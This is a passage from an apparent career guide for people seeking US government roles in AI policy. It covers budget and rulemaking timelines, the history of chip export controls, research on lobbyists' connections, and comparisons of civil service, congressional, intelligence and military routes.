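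The NDAA authorises programmes, but their funding comes through the budget, which takes about 18 months to prepare. The table shows the usual calendar for fiscal year 2028, which begins on 1 October 2027. OMB is the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

| Date | Stage | What an outsider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Spring and summer 2026 | Offices compete for a place in their agency's request | Persuade one office to ask for the money |
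| September 2026 | Agencies send their requests to OMB | Brief the OMB examiner for that agency |
| Late November 2026 | OMB returns its decisions, and agencies may appeal | Very little, unless the agency is appealing on this point |
| February 2027 | The president's budget is due in Congress | Ask members to sponsor a change |
| Spring and summer 2027 | Appropriations subcommittees write the spending bills | Offer a figure and a sentence of instructions for the agency |
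| 1 October 2027 | The year begins, often under a stopgap law at old funding levels | Wait, since stopgap laws normally bar new programmes |

Rulemaking turns a general power that Congress has granted into specific duties. The agency drafts a proposal. If it is significant, OMB reviews it and lets other departments comment. The agency then publishes the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and anyone may comment, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency must consider these comments and answer the important ones before it publishes a final rule, which usually takes effect at least 30 days later. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship* gives the example of the International Entrepreneur Rule, for immigrants who start companies. A member of Kalil's team worked on it with the Department of Homeland Security once it was clear that Congress would not pass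 an immigration law.

National security rules often skip the proposal stage. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on rulemaking, exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and the Export Control Reform Act frees the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) from most of the usual requirements. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect at once or within days and invites comments afterwards. Mondaq's *New BIS 50% Rule Will Significantly Impact US Businesses* (2025) cites the October 2022 chip controls as one of several urgent uses of this method. Outsiders who want to influence the first version of such a rule have to do so before any draft is public, because formal comments can only affect the next revision.

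### The chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In 2019 the first Trump administration restricted sales to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The restriction had little effect because suppliers argued that goods made outside the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration used the foreign direct product rule, which extends US control to goods made anywhere with American technology. Officials could then stop a Taiwanese factory from supplying Huawei.

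Researchers outside the administration saw a wider use for this rule. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials to trace what followed. Chris McGuire, who led research at NSCAI, recalls realising that the chip supply chain had a chokepoint and that the Huawei case had provided the legal means to use it. At the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan co-authored reports that called for tighter control of chips and chipmaking equipment. Such a proposal would have met the objection that weakened the first Huawei measure if it had been made before 2020, but afterwards the researchers could point to a tool that worked and argue about how widely to apply it.

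By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration, as had Jason Matheny, who had led CSET and earlier run the intelligence agencies' research arm. Chhabra, on the NSC staff, secured the cooperation of the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments. The team relied on existing law, which one former Commerce official says they stretched "as far as it could go", so they needed a BIS rule rather than a new statute. A think tank still asking Congress for a statute in 2021 would have been addressing people whose action was not needed.

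President Biden approved the plan in early 2022 but asked for narrow controls. In August, BIS privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China, and the full rule followed on 7 October. It also covered foreign-made chips, through the foreign direct product rule (CNAS, 2022). Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, did not agree to join until January 2023. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, said that the United States went first to show its commitment while talks with them continued.

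The 2022 rule applied to chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China with slower connections, which kept them outside the rule. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced the connection speed test in October 2023 with one based on performance density, which is computing power relative to a chip's size. The revised controls on chipmaking equipment drew on public comments about the first rule. Once the 2022 text was public, someone outside government could point out the loophole and suggest a measure that was harder to design around.

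Outsiders could not see the dispute over where to set the new limit, and The Wire China's account of it appeared almost two years after the decision. One person told the publication that Commerce wanted to let Nvidia sell a chip roughly equal to the A800, and that Defense, Energy, State and the White House refused. Commerce was writing the rule but could not decide its most important number alone. A memo in favour of a strict limit would have been most useful to the other three departments, which needed arguments against Commerce's proposal.

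The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the controls again in December 2024 and issued two more rules in the Biden administration's last days. It issued one, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), in response to public requests for clearer checks that chip factories could follow. The other, the AI diffusion rule, set licence requirements for chip sales worldwide, and Nvidia complained that officials had drafted it in secret. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the diffusion rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains, so the published regulation differed from actual practice for 18 months.

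The next change began on 8 December 2025, when President Donald Trump announced that China could buy Nvidia's H200 and a comparable AMD chip in return for a 25% fee. To carry this out, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) on 15 January 2026. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse licences for such chips, but it now judges each application separately, according to an analysis on JD Supra. The rule took effect the same day, and the official record lists no closing date for comments. By mid-December an outsider had little chance of preventing the sales, but could still have offered officials wording for the conditions, which include independent testing of the chips in the United States.

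In November 2026 BIS extended the controls to Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Under the main test, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that provides such a company with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), roughly the power of 760 H100 chips (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. It announced that the Treasury and the NSC had written and directed the rule. WilmerHale interprets this as a sign of disagreement between departments (*US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026).

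WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for this rule. BIS used to advise that export regulations did not cover the service of providing computing power, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it that authority. A supporter of the rule who knows this history can work on both a comment to BIS and a bill that would remove the legal doubt. If the outgoing Congress does not pass the bill, a member must reintroduce it in January.

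The Wire China's sources include people who designed the controls and have reason to emphasize their own role. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies calls CSET and NSCAI the two most influential outside institutions on this question, which is good evidence that the research was important. But CSET's ideas entered government with the people who wrote them, so nobody can tell whether the reports would have succeeded if Khan and Chhabra had stayed at Georgetown.

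### A recommendation that an official can use

In Kalil's *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, a policy entrepreneur must write a press release that will come true, stating which organisation takes which action to achieve which goal. Most think tank recommendations would fail this test. The table compares a common kind of recommendation with a version that BIS could adopt. Both are invented, as are the customer threshold and the staff costs.

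| | Weak version | Usable version |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Policymakers should stop Chinese companies evading chip controls through the cloud | BIS should specify the customer records that exporters must get from foreign data centres |
| Authority | None | Export Control Reform Act, through section 744.24 of the export regulations |
| Office | "Policymakers" | BIS, with copies to the Treasury and NSC staff |
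| Text | None | "Before export and each year afterwards, the exporter must obtain a signed list of customers using more than 1,000,000 TPP and the headquarters country of each customer's ultimate parent." |
| Cost | None | Four analysts at $200,000 each, or $800,000 a year, plus exporters' own costs |
| Date | "Urgently" | Comment to reach BIS by 19 January 2027 |

The usable version is much easier to attack, but officials can also amend it. If a data centre company called the threshold too low, an official who agreed could raise it and keep the rest. The weak version has no terms to amend. Knowledge of the legal dispute also affected the design, which places the proposed duty on the company that exports the hardware. BIS clearly regulates that company, so the duty depends less on whether BIS may control the renting of computing power.

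The cost line shows why the calendar matters, because BIS would have had to include the $800,000 in the 2028 budget request that agencies sent to OMB in September 2026. The remaining options are to persuade Congress to add the money in spring 2027 or to use existing staff, but by September 2025 BIS had lost at least 30% of its export policy and licensing staff. An author who knew this would also prepare a version that needs no new analysts, for instance by having exporters keep the lists and show them to BIS only on request. Kalil took the same approach with his own boss, drafting an email before asking the boss to send it.

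A one-page memo still needs research behind it. Renaissance Philanthropy advises authors to be ready to explain why earlier efforts failed, what evidence supports each option, who will object, and whether the agency has the staff to carry out the idea. An official may ask only two of these questions, but authors cannot know which ones in advance.

### Ways to learn without government service

Kalil and Moss learned procedure in office, but neither claims that everyone must. Kalil thinks outsiders can succeed if at least one partner inside government will carry the proposal forward. Moss's experience supports this. He and Ben Leo drew up a plan for what became the US International Development Finance Corporation and took it to Senator Bob Corker, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. Corker called it a terrible idea and gave his reasons. They returned with answers, and by the third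 conversation his aide was suggesting improvements. Moss had already served at the State Department, but he still needed Corker's objections to learn what was wrong with the plan. Someone with a good introduction and no government record could have learned the same things from those meetings, though people often make such contacts through government service.

An experienced partner can supply much of what a newcomer lacks. Jennifer Erickson, a former White House science official, worked with Greg Segal, who founded a non-profit, to end one contractor's monopoly over the US organ transplant network. They emphasised kidneys because dialysis accounts for about 1% of the federal budget. Within about two years, an executive order on kidney health included a directive on organ donation, and Congress later opened the contract to competition. Segal could draw on Erickson's knowledge of the White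 House without having worked there himself. This account comes from Renaissance Philanthropy, which uses it to encourage donors to support such people and does not count similar partnerships that failed.

Courses teach the public part of the subject well. The Aspen Policy Academy runs workshops, and Horizon publishes guides. The Federation of American Scientists helped more than 100 outside authors develop proposals for the administration that took office in 2025, according to its *How Policy Entrepreneurs Can Seize the Presidential Transition Opportunity*. A diligent reader could learn the four procedures above in a few weeks. A short placement in Congress adds practice, since someone who arrives in January can watch a defence bill from the first requests to the final vote. Government posts differ considerably in which procedures they teach.

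In the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *You're probably underestimating what you can contribute*, Remco Zwetsloot, who leads the institute, argues that it is hard to know from outside what one needs to learn. Horizon places people in government, so it has an interest in this view, but the 2023 chip dispute supports it. A student of the interagency process would have known that four departments had to agree, but only people in or near the meetings knew in time to use it that three of them opposed Commerce.

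All of this evidence comes from practitioners' memories of their successes, and Moss says that the failure rate is huge. The claim that service is necessary looks too strong. A researcher who mainly wants to write proposals that officials can use could probably learn enough from a course, a short placement and an experienced colleague. Several years in government are more valuable to someone who expects to run negotiations between departments, or whose subject is too secret for friends in government to discuss.

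### How quickly the knowledge dates

Some parts of this knowledge last much longer than others. The Administrative Procedure Act dates from 1946, and the budget calendar changes little from decade to decade. The names and membership of NSC committees can change with each president, who normally issues a new memorandum on how the council will work. Knowledge of who really decides a question can be out of date within months.

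Chip policy officials lost jobs and influence under the second Trump administration. In April 2025 the president dismissed David Feith, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, whom he had appointed only months earlier. The administration later closed Feith's directorate, which had helped design the Biden administration's chip controls, and cut the rest of the NSC staff deeply. In July the State Department closed its office for critical and emerging technology. A former State Department official told The Wire China that a few people were increasingly making the decisions on AI, particularly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House adviser David Sacks. BIS staff did not help draft new controls on chip design software.

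An official who left in January 2025 might have spent four years learning how to get Commerce, Defense, Energy and State to agree. By that summer, a company that wanted to sell chips to China was better off approaching the president, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did. In November 2026 the National Security Council was again helping to write the most important new rule, now with the Treasury, which had not been among the four departments in 2022. The former official's skill had regained some of its value, but the people she needed to call would have changed twice in two years.

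She would still have known that a presidential announcement needs a rule to carry it out, and that the rule's details remain open for a few weeks. Former officials can keep the rest of their knowledge current by talking regularly to people still in government, which is also how outsiders learn it. The knowledge transfers poorly to other countries. British ministers usually settle a common position by writing round to the relevant cabinet committee, and Parliament has no annual defence bill that carries unrelated measures.

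### Whether insiders propose only what is easy

Some people avoid government because they fear it will teach them to think small. Moss partly agrees, saying that officials judge feasibility better than outsiders do but lack the time and space for large ideas. Kalil looked for subjects that nobody had yet organised to oppose. Nanotechnology research suited him because hardly anyone in Washington outside the science agencies had heard of it, and the initiative he helped start has since received $38 billion. But the same habit would steer a person away from AI regulation, where rich companies already oppose many proposals.

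The chip controls are evidence against the objection. They were costly, allies were reluctant, and Nvidia and the equipment makers fought them, but officials still adopted a policy whose severity surprised industry analysts. However, the people who designed the controls had worked out the central idea before they joined the administration, and they moved quickly once inside. Their example suggests that service need not destroy an ambition someone already has. It is less reassuring for a graduate who enters government without firm views and spends ten years learning which proposals get through.

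Insiders may also come to prefer the quickest policy tool. Biden's team could act in 2022 because existing law let BIS write a rule without waiting for Congress. A statute would have taken longer and might not have passed, but a later president could not have changed it alone. The second Trump administration needed only another BIS rule to open the way for sales of the H200.

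## Contacts and credibility

An outsider who has learned the procedures can work out which office will decide a question, but getting anyone there to talk to them and believe them depends on whom they know and what those people think of them. The term "connections" covers three separate advantages: access (officials answer their calls), information (they know who is currently deciding what), and credibility (people believe them).

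People often have contacts, credibility or inside knowledge without the other two. A former aide's old colleagues may take her calls but discount her arguments because they know which company pays her. Officials may trust a professor's papers on chip manufacturing without having met him. A junior official may know who has a draft but be unable to get a senior person to return his call.

Officials gain access to people by working with them every day. This access is strongest with former bosses and colleagues, and lasts only while they hold influential posts. Officials also get information from the meetings they attend and the drafts they receive. They lose both when they leave, and then depend on what friends in government are free to tell them. Such information is most useful to an employer that has a proposal ready and needs to know when to send it and to whom, as in the 2023 dispute over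 chip limits.

Credibility depends on the audience. People who have seen someone's work can judge it directly, so an analyst whose secret reports were usually right may have a high reputation among a few dozen readers and none outside that group. People who haven't seen the work go by job title, so a former under secretary will probably impress a journalist more than a former desk officer will, even if the desk officer knows the subject better. AI safety researchers, whose trust OpenAI's national security adviser needs, may not be impressed by either.

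### What contacts are worth to lobbyists

Most of the good evidence on contacts is about lobbyists. A 1995 law requires US lobbying firms to report what each client paid, the issues covered and the lobbyists who did the work, so economists can compare the revenue of lobbyists who know different politicians.

Well-connected lobbyists may also be cleverer than others, or understand Congress better, which makes it hard to isolate the value of their contacts. Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, addressed this by studying lobbyists who were former congressional aides and whose old boss left Congress. A senator's retirement doesn't change what a former aide knows about legislation, so if the aide's revenue then falls, clients must have been paying for the connection to the senator.

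The study followed lobbyists in six-month periods from 1998 to 2008. Its model relates the logarithm of a lobbyist's revenue to the number of serving politicians that person once worked for. A separate term for each lobbyist controls for fixed qualities such as talent, and other terms control for changes that affected everyone with ties to the same party and chamber, such as a party's loss of the Senate. The estimate therefore compares lobbyists who lost a connection with similar lobbyists who kept theirs. Politicians' departures affected 233 lobbyists, 88 of them through the Senate.

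| Politician who left Congress | Change in the former aide's lobbying revenue |
|---|---|
| Any senator | Down 24% |
| Senator on the Finance Committee | Down 36% |
| Senator on the Appropriations Committee | Down 31% |
| House member on the Ways and Means Committee | Down 35% |
| Any House member | Down about 8%, which could be chance |
| Member of either chamber on none of its main tax and spending committees | No measurable change |

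For the median former aide, a 24% fall is about $182,000 a year. This figure includes all revenue from contracts the lobbyist worked on, usually with colleagues, so the loss in salary would be smaller. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that revenue did not decline before the senator left, dropped sharply in the first six months afterwards, and was still about 20% lower three years later. They call such connections a perishable asset, and suggest that an aide with a powerful boss may do best to leave while the boss is still in office.

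The last row of the table is a warning for anyone who expects to profit from contacts in AI policy. Much of that policy goes through other committees, such as Armed Services or Commerce, whose members have less control over taxes and spending. A former aide to one of those members may know the right people for an AI bill and still find that clients will not pay extra for those contacts. However, the groups in the study were small, so it could have missed a modest effect.

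*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) examines whether lobbyists stick to a subject or to a politician. It covers the whole federal lobbying industry from 1999 to 2008, about 37,000 people, and counts lobbyists as connected to any politician whose campaign they had donated to. When a legislator changed committees, for example from health to defence, connected lobbyists were more likely than others to take up the new subject too. The overlap in new subjects was 17% to 77% higher for connected pairs, depending on the statistical controls.

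This pattern was much weaker among specialists, and it disappeared when the lobbyist and the politician belonged to different parties. A specialist here is a lobbyist who does at least a quarter of their work, by value, on the same issue every year. This is a crude measure of knowledge, since a lobbyist can work on one issue for years without understanding it well.

Clients paid more for contacts than for specialisation. The amount on a lobbying report was 8% to 10% higher if the team included someone connected to a politician who dealt with the issue, and 3% to 5% higher if it included a relevant specialist. White House experience carried the largest premium, roughly 20% for a team made up entirely of people who had worked there. When an issue became prominent in Congress, specialists on it did not earn more, because generalists moved in to share the work. Contacts may therefore cost more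 because they are harder to replace, and expertise could matter just as much to the result.

The contacts in these studies are politicians, but staff do most of the daily work in Congress. *Labor Markets, Policymaking, and Representation in Congress* (McCrain 2020), a dissertation that includes his 2018 article on the subject, matched lobbying reports from 2000 to 2016 with the job histories of congressional staff and counted each lobbyist's ties to former coworkers. An increase of one standard deviation in these ties, which an aide could gain in a year or two in the right posts, predicted 18% more revenue in the first year of lobbying. According to McCrain's summary in *Cashing In On Connections*, going from 70 contacts to 128 predicted about $155,000 more in a year.

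McCrain describes two ways for an aide to build such a network. One is to stay in an office and rise as senior staff leave, although the boss may lose an election first. The other is to move between offices, which is faster, and each move makes the next one easier because the aide hears about more vacancies. A wide network among staff is probably safer than one powerful friend, since an election rarely removes everyone in it.

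McCrain's evidence is weaker than the study of departing senators in one respect, because he compares people with different numbers of contacts, and a sociable, capable aide might both collect more contacts and win more business. The result held when he tried to separate skill from contacts in several ways, but statistical controls cannot capture everything that makes a person good at the job.

An organisation can also gain contacts when one of its people goes into government. Egerod and McCrain found that lobbying firms earned 36% more, or roughly $320,000 a year, after one of their lobbyists left for a government post. Ties to congressional offices were worth more than ties to agencies. A think tank whose researchers regularly take government jobs could gain contacts in the same way, and the researchers who stay would get some of the access without having served.

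### Why researchers and advocates differ from lobbyists

All of these studies measure money, whereas an AI advocate wants a change in policy. The two probably go together to some extent, because clients would not keep paying for contacts that never helped them. But Blanes i Vidal and colleagues say they have no direct evidence of what clients get in return. Strickland (2023) notes in *The contingent value of connections* that former legislators who lobby achieve favourable outcomes more often than other lobbyists. That may be partly because the clients who can afford them are rich and well organised, which gives them other advantages.

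The figures on individual earnings also come from firms that lobby for outside clients. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues left out people who lobby for their own employer, such as policy staff at OpenAI or an advocacy group, because nobody can tell how much revenue they bring in. Contacts seem to be a smaller part of these in-house lobbyists' work. In Bertrand and colleagues' data, in-house lobbyists were less than half as likely as outside lobbyists to have donated to a politician's campaign.

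Former agency officials differ even more from the people in these samples. They tend to have had longer careers and more specialised work than congressional aides. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues suspect that such people rely less on connections and more on expertise. This fits the finding that contacts in agencies are worth less to lobbying firms than contacts in Congress. Someone who leaves the Commerce Department after five years on chip exports should probably expect employers to pay mainly for what she knows about them.

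Of the jobs considered here, an advocate's is closest to a lobbyist's. An advocate who needs a member of Congress to sponsor an amendment this week benefits from knowing that member's legislative director. A think tank researcher can manage with fewer contacts, because officials can read her paper without meeting her, and a good paper may lead to a meeting. She still benefits from contacts who will tell her which question to write about, but a few well-placed people could be enough.

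The data end in 2016, before AI became a major subject of legislation. If few people understand both frontier models and Congress, AI specialists might earn a larger premium than specialists did in these studies. But generalists may move into AI policy, as they have into other fashionable subjects. Little evidence supports either possibility yet.

### Whether people believe former officials

None of the lobbying studies directly measured credibility, which is harder to measure than revenue. McCrain argues that legislators trust a former aide more readily than a stranger because the legislator and the aide share experiences and preferences, so checking what the aide says takes less effort. This is part of his explanation of why contacts pay, but he did not test it separately. Politicians do describe their behaviour this way. In 2006 John Boehner, a Republican who later became Speaker of the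 House, wrote that many of the lobbyists who came to members' offices were in practice "complete mysteries". He added that members could not tell the honest ones from the rest without long personal relationships.

Bertrand and colleagues provide indirect evidence that knowledge can also get a person heard by politicians. In the theory they start from, a politician who hears from only one biased adviser cannot tell how much that adviser is exaggerating. Adding a second adviser with the opposite bias makes both more careful, since each can contradict the other. A politician who wants to learn should therefore listen to people from both sides, and most of all to experts.

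The data fit this prediction. On average, 17% of the non-specialist lobbyists connected to a politician belonged to the other party, compared with about 26% of the specialists. For Democratic politicians the share rose from 12% to 27%, and for Republicans from 22% to about 27%. Politicians seem more willing to hear from someone in the other party if that person knows the subject. But the effect is limited, since specialists from the other party made up less than 8% of a politician's connected lobbyists, while non-specialists from the politician's own party made up 59%.

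The nearest evidence on public opinion comes from survey experiments by the political scientists James Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp. They found that Americans' support for using force abroad shifted modestly depending on which views respondents were told senior military leaders held. This finding may not apply to support for a rule on AI testing, and a retired officer may have less influence than a serving one.

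None of this research concerns AI. Researchers could fairly easily test whether service makes a person more credible on AI. They could send officials the same memo on model security, naming the author as a former CIA analyst in half the copies and as a university researcher in the rest, and ask how convincing they found it. Until someone does this, the claim rests on analogy and on employers' apparent belief in it.

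Advocates act as if such credentials help. In March 2026 a group wrote to the leaders of the two armed services committees about the Pentagon's threat to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The letter, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), begins by presenting the signers as leaders in national security, business, civil society and technology from across the political parties. The government still made the designation that month. One letter is not enough to tell whether the signers' standing had any effect, but the outcome shows that standing alone may not be enough against a determined White House.

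### Baker, Beall and Carson

James Baker led the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, from 2015 to 2025. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 as strategist-in-residence. According to Defense One's *Former head of ‘Pentagon’s think tank’ joins Anthropic* (2026), he will lead analysis of how AI affects American institutions and competition with China.

Baker's contacts in the current administration are unlikely to be the main reason Anthropic appointed him. The administration closed his old office in March 2025 and restored only a smaller version in October. When he joined Anthropic, federal agencies were phasing out the company's products on the president's orders. His expertise is easier to connect with the new job. In 2016 his office produced a study which argued that robotics and AI would make war cheaper and faster, and would reduce the advantage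 of very expensive equipment. Many intelligence analysts leave government with no comparable public work, but this study became the basis for an unclassified report in 2017, so people outside government could judge at least some of the thinking.

Mark Beall went from defence work into advocacy. He directed AI strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the Pentagon set up in 2018 to spread the use of AI across the armed forces. He then co-founded Gladstone AI, a consultancy that wrote a report for the State Department on the dangers of advanced AI. By March 2024 he had left to run a political committee on AI safety. He later joined the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, as president of government affairs, and testified in June 2025 before the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. His Pentagon post was directly relevant to a committee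 concerned with a military rival, more than it would have been to a hearing on AI and copyright.

Brad Carson was a politician before he worked in defence. He represented Oklahoma in the House as a Democrat from 2001 to 2005, served in Iraq as a naval intelligence officer, and held senior Pentagon posts until 2016, including under secretary of the Army. He became president of the University of Tulsa in 2021 and later co-founded Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards. His access to Congress could come from his time as a member, his Pentagon posts, or contacts he made elsewhere, so his career is weak evidence of what defence service alone would have given him.

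These three men are easy to find because they succeeded, so their careers do not show how often such a move works. Three successes would be encouraging if 30 officials had tried something similar, but a reason not to try if 3,000 had. All three also left government after senior or specialised posts, so a junior analyst with three years' service would be applying with a very different record. A fair estimate of how much government service helps would require tracking everyone who left a particular office in a given year, including those who ended up in unrelated work, and comparing them with similar people who had never served.

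### When a credential becomes a liability

A reputation that helps with one audience can hurt with another. In Washington, the most common cause is party affiliation, and an aide can't control which party wins the next election. Bertrand and colleagues found that lobbyists with ties to a party earned more when that party was in power. Over the ten years they studied, eight of them under Republican presidents, teams of Republican lobbyists earned about 9% more than teams without a party tie, and Democratic teams earned about 6% more.

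Career officials are less exposed to this risk. Baker ran his office under presidents of both parties, which a political appointee could hardly have done. Former politicians can reduce the risk by working with someone from the other party. In November 2025 Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced a network of political committees to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Each could speak to members of his own party. Less prominent people can do something similar by co-writing with someone who has worked for the other party.

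A former employer can be as damaging as a party label. Collin Burns found this when he moved from AI companies into government. The Commerce Department chose the former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher to lead CAISI in April 2026, but he was out of the post within days. Accounts of what happened differ.

The Commerce Department's version first appeared in The Daily Signal, a conservative news outlet. In *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Mitchell (2026) reported that the department had selected Chris Fall while Burns was still completing the steps required to start work. A department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said it had decided to go in another direction. By this account, Commerce simply changed its mind, and Burns may never have fully taken office.

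The Washington Post reported instead that Burns was asked to resign and that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic. MeriTalk later repeated this explanation. In an August letter to the Commerce Secretary, Khanna (2026) described Burns as "ousted just four days into his tenure" and said many people blamed the administration's hostility towards his former employer.

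Some of these differences are smaller than they look. A new official can spend his first four days on paperwork, so Burns could have been in office and still completing the formalities. The real disagreement is about who made the decision and why. The official Mitchell quotes gave no reason for preferring Fall. Khanna is a Democrat criticising a Republican administration, and he reports what others believe without adding evidence. The Post's explanation fits the timing, because the government had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk only a month earlier. It is more plausible, but no official has publicly confirmed it in any of these reports.

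If the Post is right, Burns lost the job because of the same experience that qualified him to test frontier models. Someone who had worked only at OpenAI might have kept it, and Burns's Anthropic background might have caused no trouble two years earlier. An applicant cannot predict which company will be out of favour, but can find out who has to approve an appointment besides the office that makes the offer. Before resigning from a current job, an applicant would be sensible to ask whether those people have seen a full list of their former employers.

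## Choosing between the civil service, Congress, intelligence, the military and fellowships

Routes into government differ greatly in how long applicants must wait and how long they must stay, and these differences can decide the choice before applicants compare career capital. For example, someone with three months' savings cannot wait a year for a job at an intelligence agency, however good its training.

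The table gives the terms for US citizens at the end of 2026. Most civil servants are paid on the General Schedule (GS), which runs from GS-1 to GS-15. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* gives the average for ordinary federal hiring, a notice on Opportunity Desk (2026) gives Horizon's salaries, and Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* (2025) gives Tech Force pay. The other salaries are rounded estimates, and a dash marks an unconfirmed point.

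| Route | Application to start | Minimum commitment | Pay at entry | Clearance | Speaking about the work afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agency | About 100 days on average, longer with a clearance | None | $58,000 to $71,000 for a graduate at GS-7 or GS-9 in Washington | Depends on the post | Free, apart from classified and other protected information |
| Congressional staff | Weeks to a few months | None | $45,000 to $60,000 | Usually none | Mostly free in law, but offices expect discretion |
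| Intelligence agency | Often a year or more | Usually none | Close to a federal agency's | TS/SCI | Lifelong review before publication |
| Active-duty officer | Six months to a year or more | Three to five years, then reserve status up to eight | $50,000 plus housing and food allowances | Secret or higher | Review of writing that may touch on classified work |
| Reserve officer by direct commission | Six months to a year | Often eight years, partly inactive | $11,000 a year, part-time, for a new captain | Secret or higher | As for active duty |
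| Horizon fellow | Nine to twelve months | One to two years of funding | $78,000 junior, $130,000 standard, $190,000 or more senior | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
| TechCongress fellow | — | About a year | — | Usually none | As for Congress |
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Weeks to months | Set by agreement, at first up to two years | Usually the home employer's salary | Depends on the post | As for an agency |
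| US Tech Force | Three months at best in 2026, often much longer | One to two years | $130,000 to $195,000 | Depends on the post | As for an agency |

### Agencies and Congress

A first job in a federal agency teaches one office's procedures thoroughly. A new analyst at the Bureau of Industry and Security would see how a draft becomes a published rule and get to know the officials in other departments who comment on it, but might go years without speaking to a member of Congress. 80,000 Hours thinks agency work suits people who can cope with bureaucracy, while Congress suits people who like fast, sociable and political work on many subjects at once. Few people start at the White House, and most of its staff arrive after years in Congress, agencies or think tanks.

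Agency posts most often disappoint because the work is narrower or slower than the applicant expected, and lately because the office may shrink. The government lost more than 300,000 employees in 2025, according to Federal News Network. However, Newhouse (2026), in *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center*, reports that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, now wants early-career workers to make up at least 33% of outside hires. This target doesn't guarantee funding, so an applicant should still ask whether a particular office has money for the post.

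Congressional aides learn how amendments and spending requests move through Congress, and they meet staff from dozens of offices. Aides can also start sooner than people who take the other routes. The drawbacks are low pay, long hours and a lot of routine work. An aide who joins to work on AI may spend only an hour a week on it, and the rest on other work such as farm policy and constituents' requests for flags.

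### Intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies train new analysts in judgement more systematically than most policy employers do. US agencies share a set of analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assigns percentage ranges to terms of probability. An analyst who writes that a Chinese company is "likely" to have obtained banned chips means a chance of 55% to 80%. She must also say how reliable her sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, and consider other explanations. Colleagues and editors challenge the draft before a policymaker reads it. These habits are useful in AI governance, where people must often judge from incomplete evidence whether a model is dangerous or how much progress a rival has made.

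Intelligence analysts learn less about making policy. By professional custom, they tell officials what is happening and what may follow, but leave recommendations to others. A China analyst could spend years briefing the officials who write chip controls without drafting any of the rules herself. Most of her contacts would be other analysts and the officials who read her reports.

Intelligence officers also leave with almost no work they can show an employer. Gordon (2026), in *How to make the most of your summer in DC*, a guide for interns, says that many policy jobs ask for a writing sample and that a policy memo is the most widely useful kind. A former analyst may have written two hundred papers and be unable to share any of them. Her old managers can praise her only in general terms, and some agencies want to check her CV before she sends it out.

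Employers may also misread the experience. In The Cipher Brief's *How to Look Before you Leap from Government to the Private Sector*, a former CIA officer who joined a technology start-up warns that large companies tend to see a case officer, who recruits and handles foreign agents, as a salesperson. Some confuse the CIA with law enforcement. For lobbying jobs, former committee staff are usually better qualified than former CIA officers because they know Congress. The former officer also thinks that start-ups value a year at another start-up far more than a decade or more at the agency. Analysts seem to do better in threat intelligence and in trust and safety, the teams that track hostile users. The warning about start-ups is probably too pessimistic for AI companies, which have such teams, and the OpenAI and Anthropic posts described earlier count intelligence work as relevant experience.

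Looking for the next job takes longer for officers who work in a secure building, because they cannot use their own phones or browse freely there. The writer in The Cipher Brief met 40 to 60 people over about eight months, fitting calls and research around the working day. Applicants can prepare before joining by publishing one or two good papers that they can still show years later. A temporary posting to a policy department also helps by adding contacts and drafting experience.

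### Active military service

Active military service requires the longest commitment. An army officer who enters through Officer Candidate School normally owes three years on active duty, one with a four-year college training scholarship owes four, and a West Point graduate owes five. Each owes eight years in total but can usually spend the rest in an inactive reserve, where they don't train regularly but can be recalled to active duty. Officers generally cannot resign before their active-duty obligation ends, while civil servants can leave with two weeks' notice.

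Officers receive responsibility early in return. A 23-year-old lieutenant may lead a platoon of about 30 soldiers and be responsible for their training, discipline and equipment, while a congressional aide of the same age might supervise an intern. That experience is useful to any employer that needs managers. It also gives former officers credibility with defence audiences, because they can explain what a tired commander would do with an unreliable targeting system. But for the posts described earlier, companies ask for years of experience in security or AI, and leading an infantry platoon provides only part of that experience.

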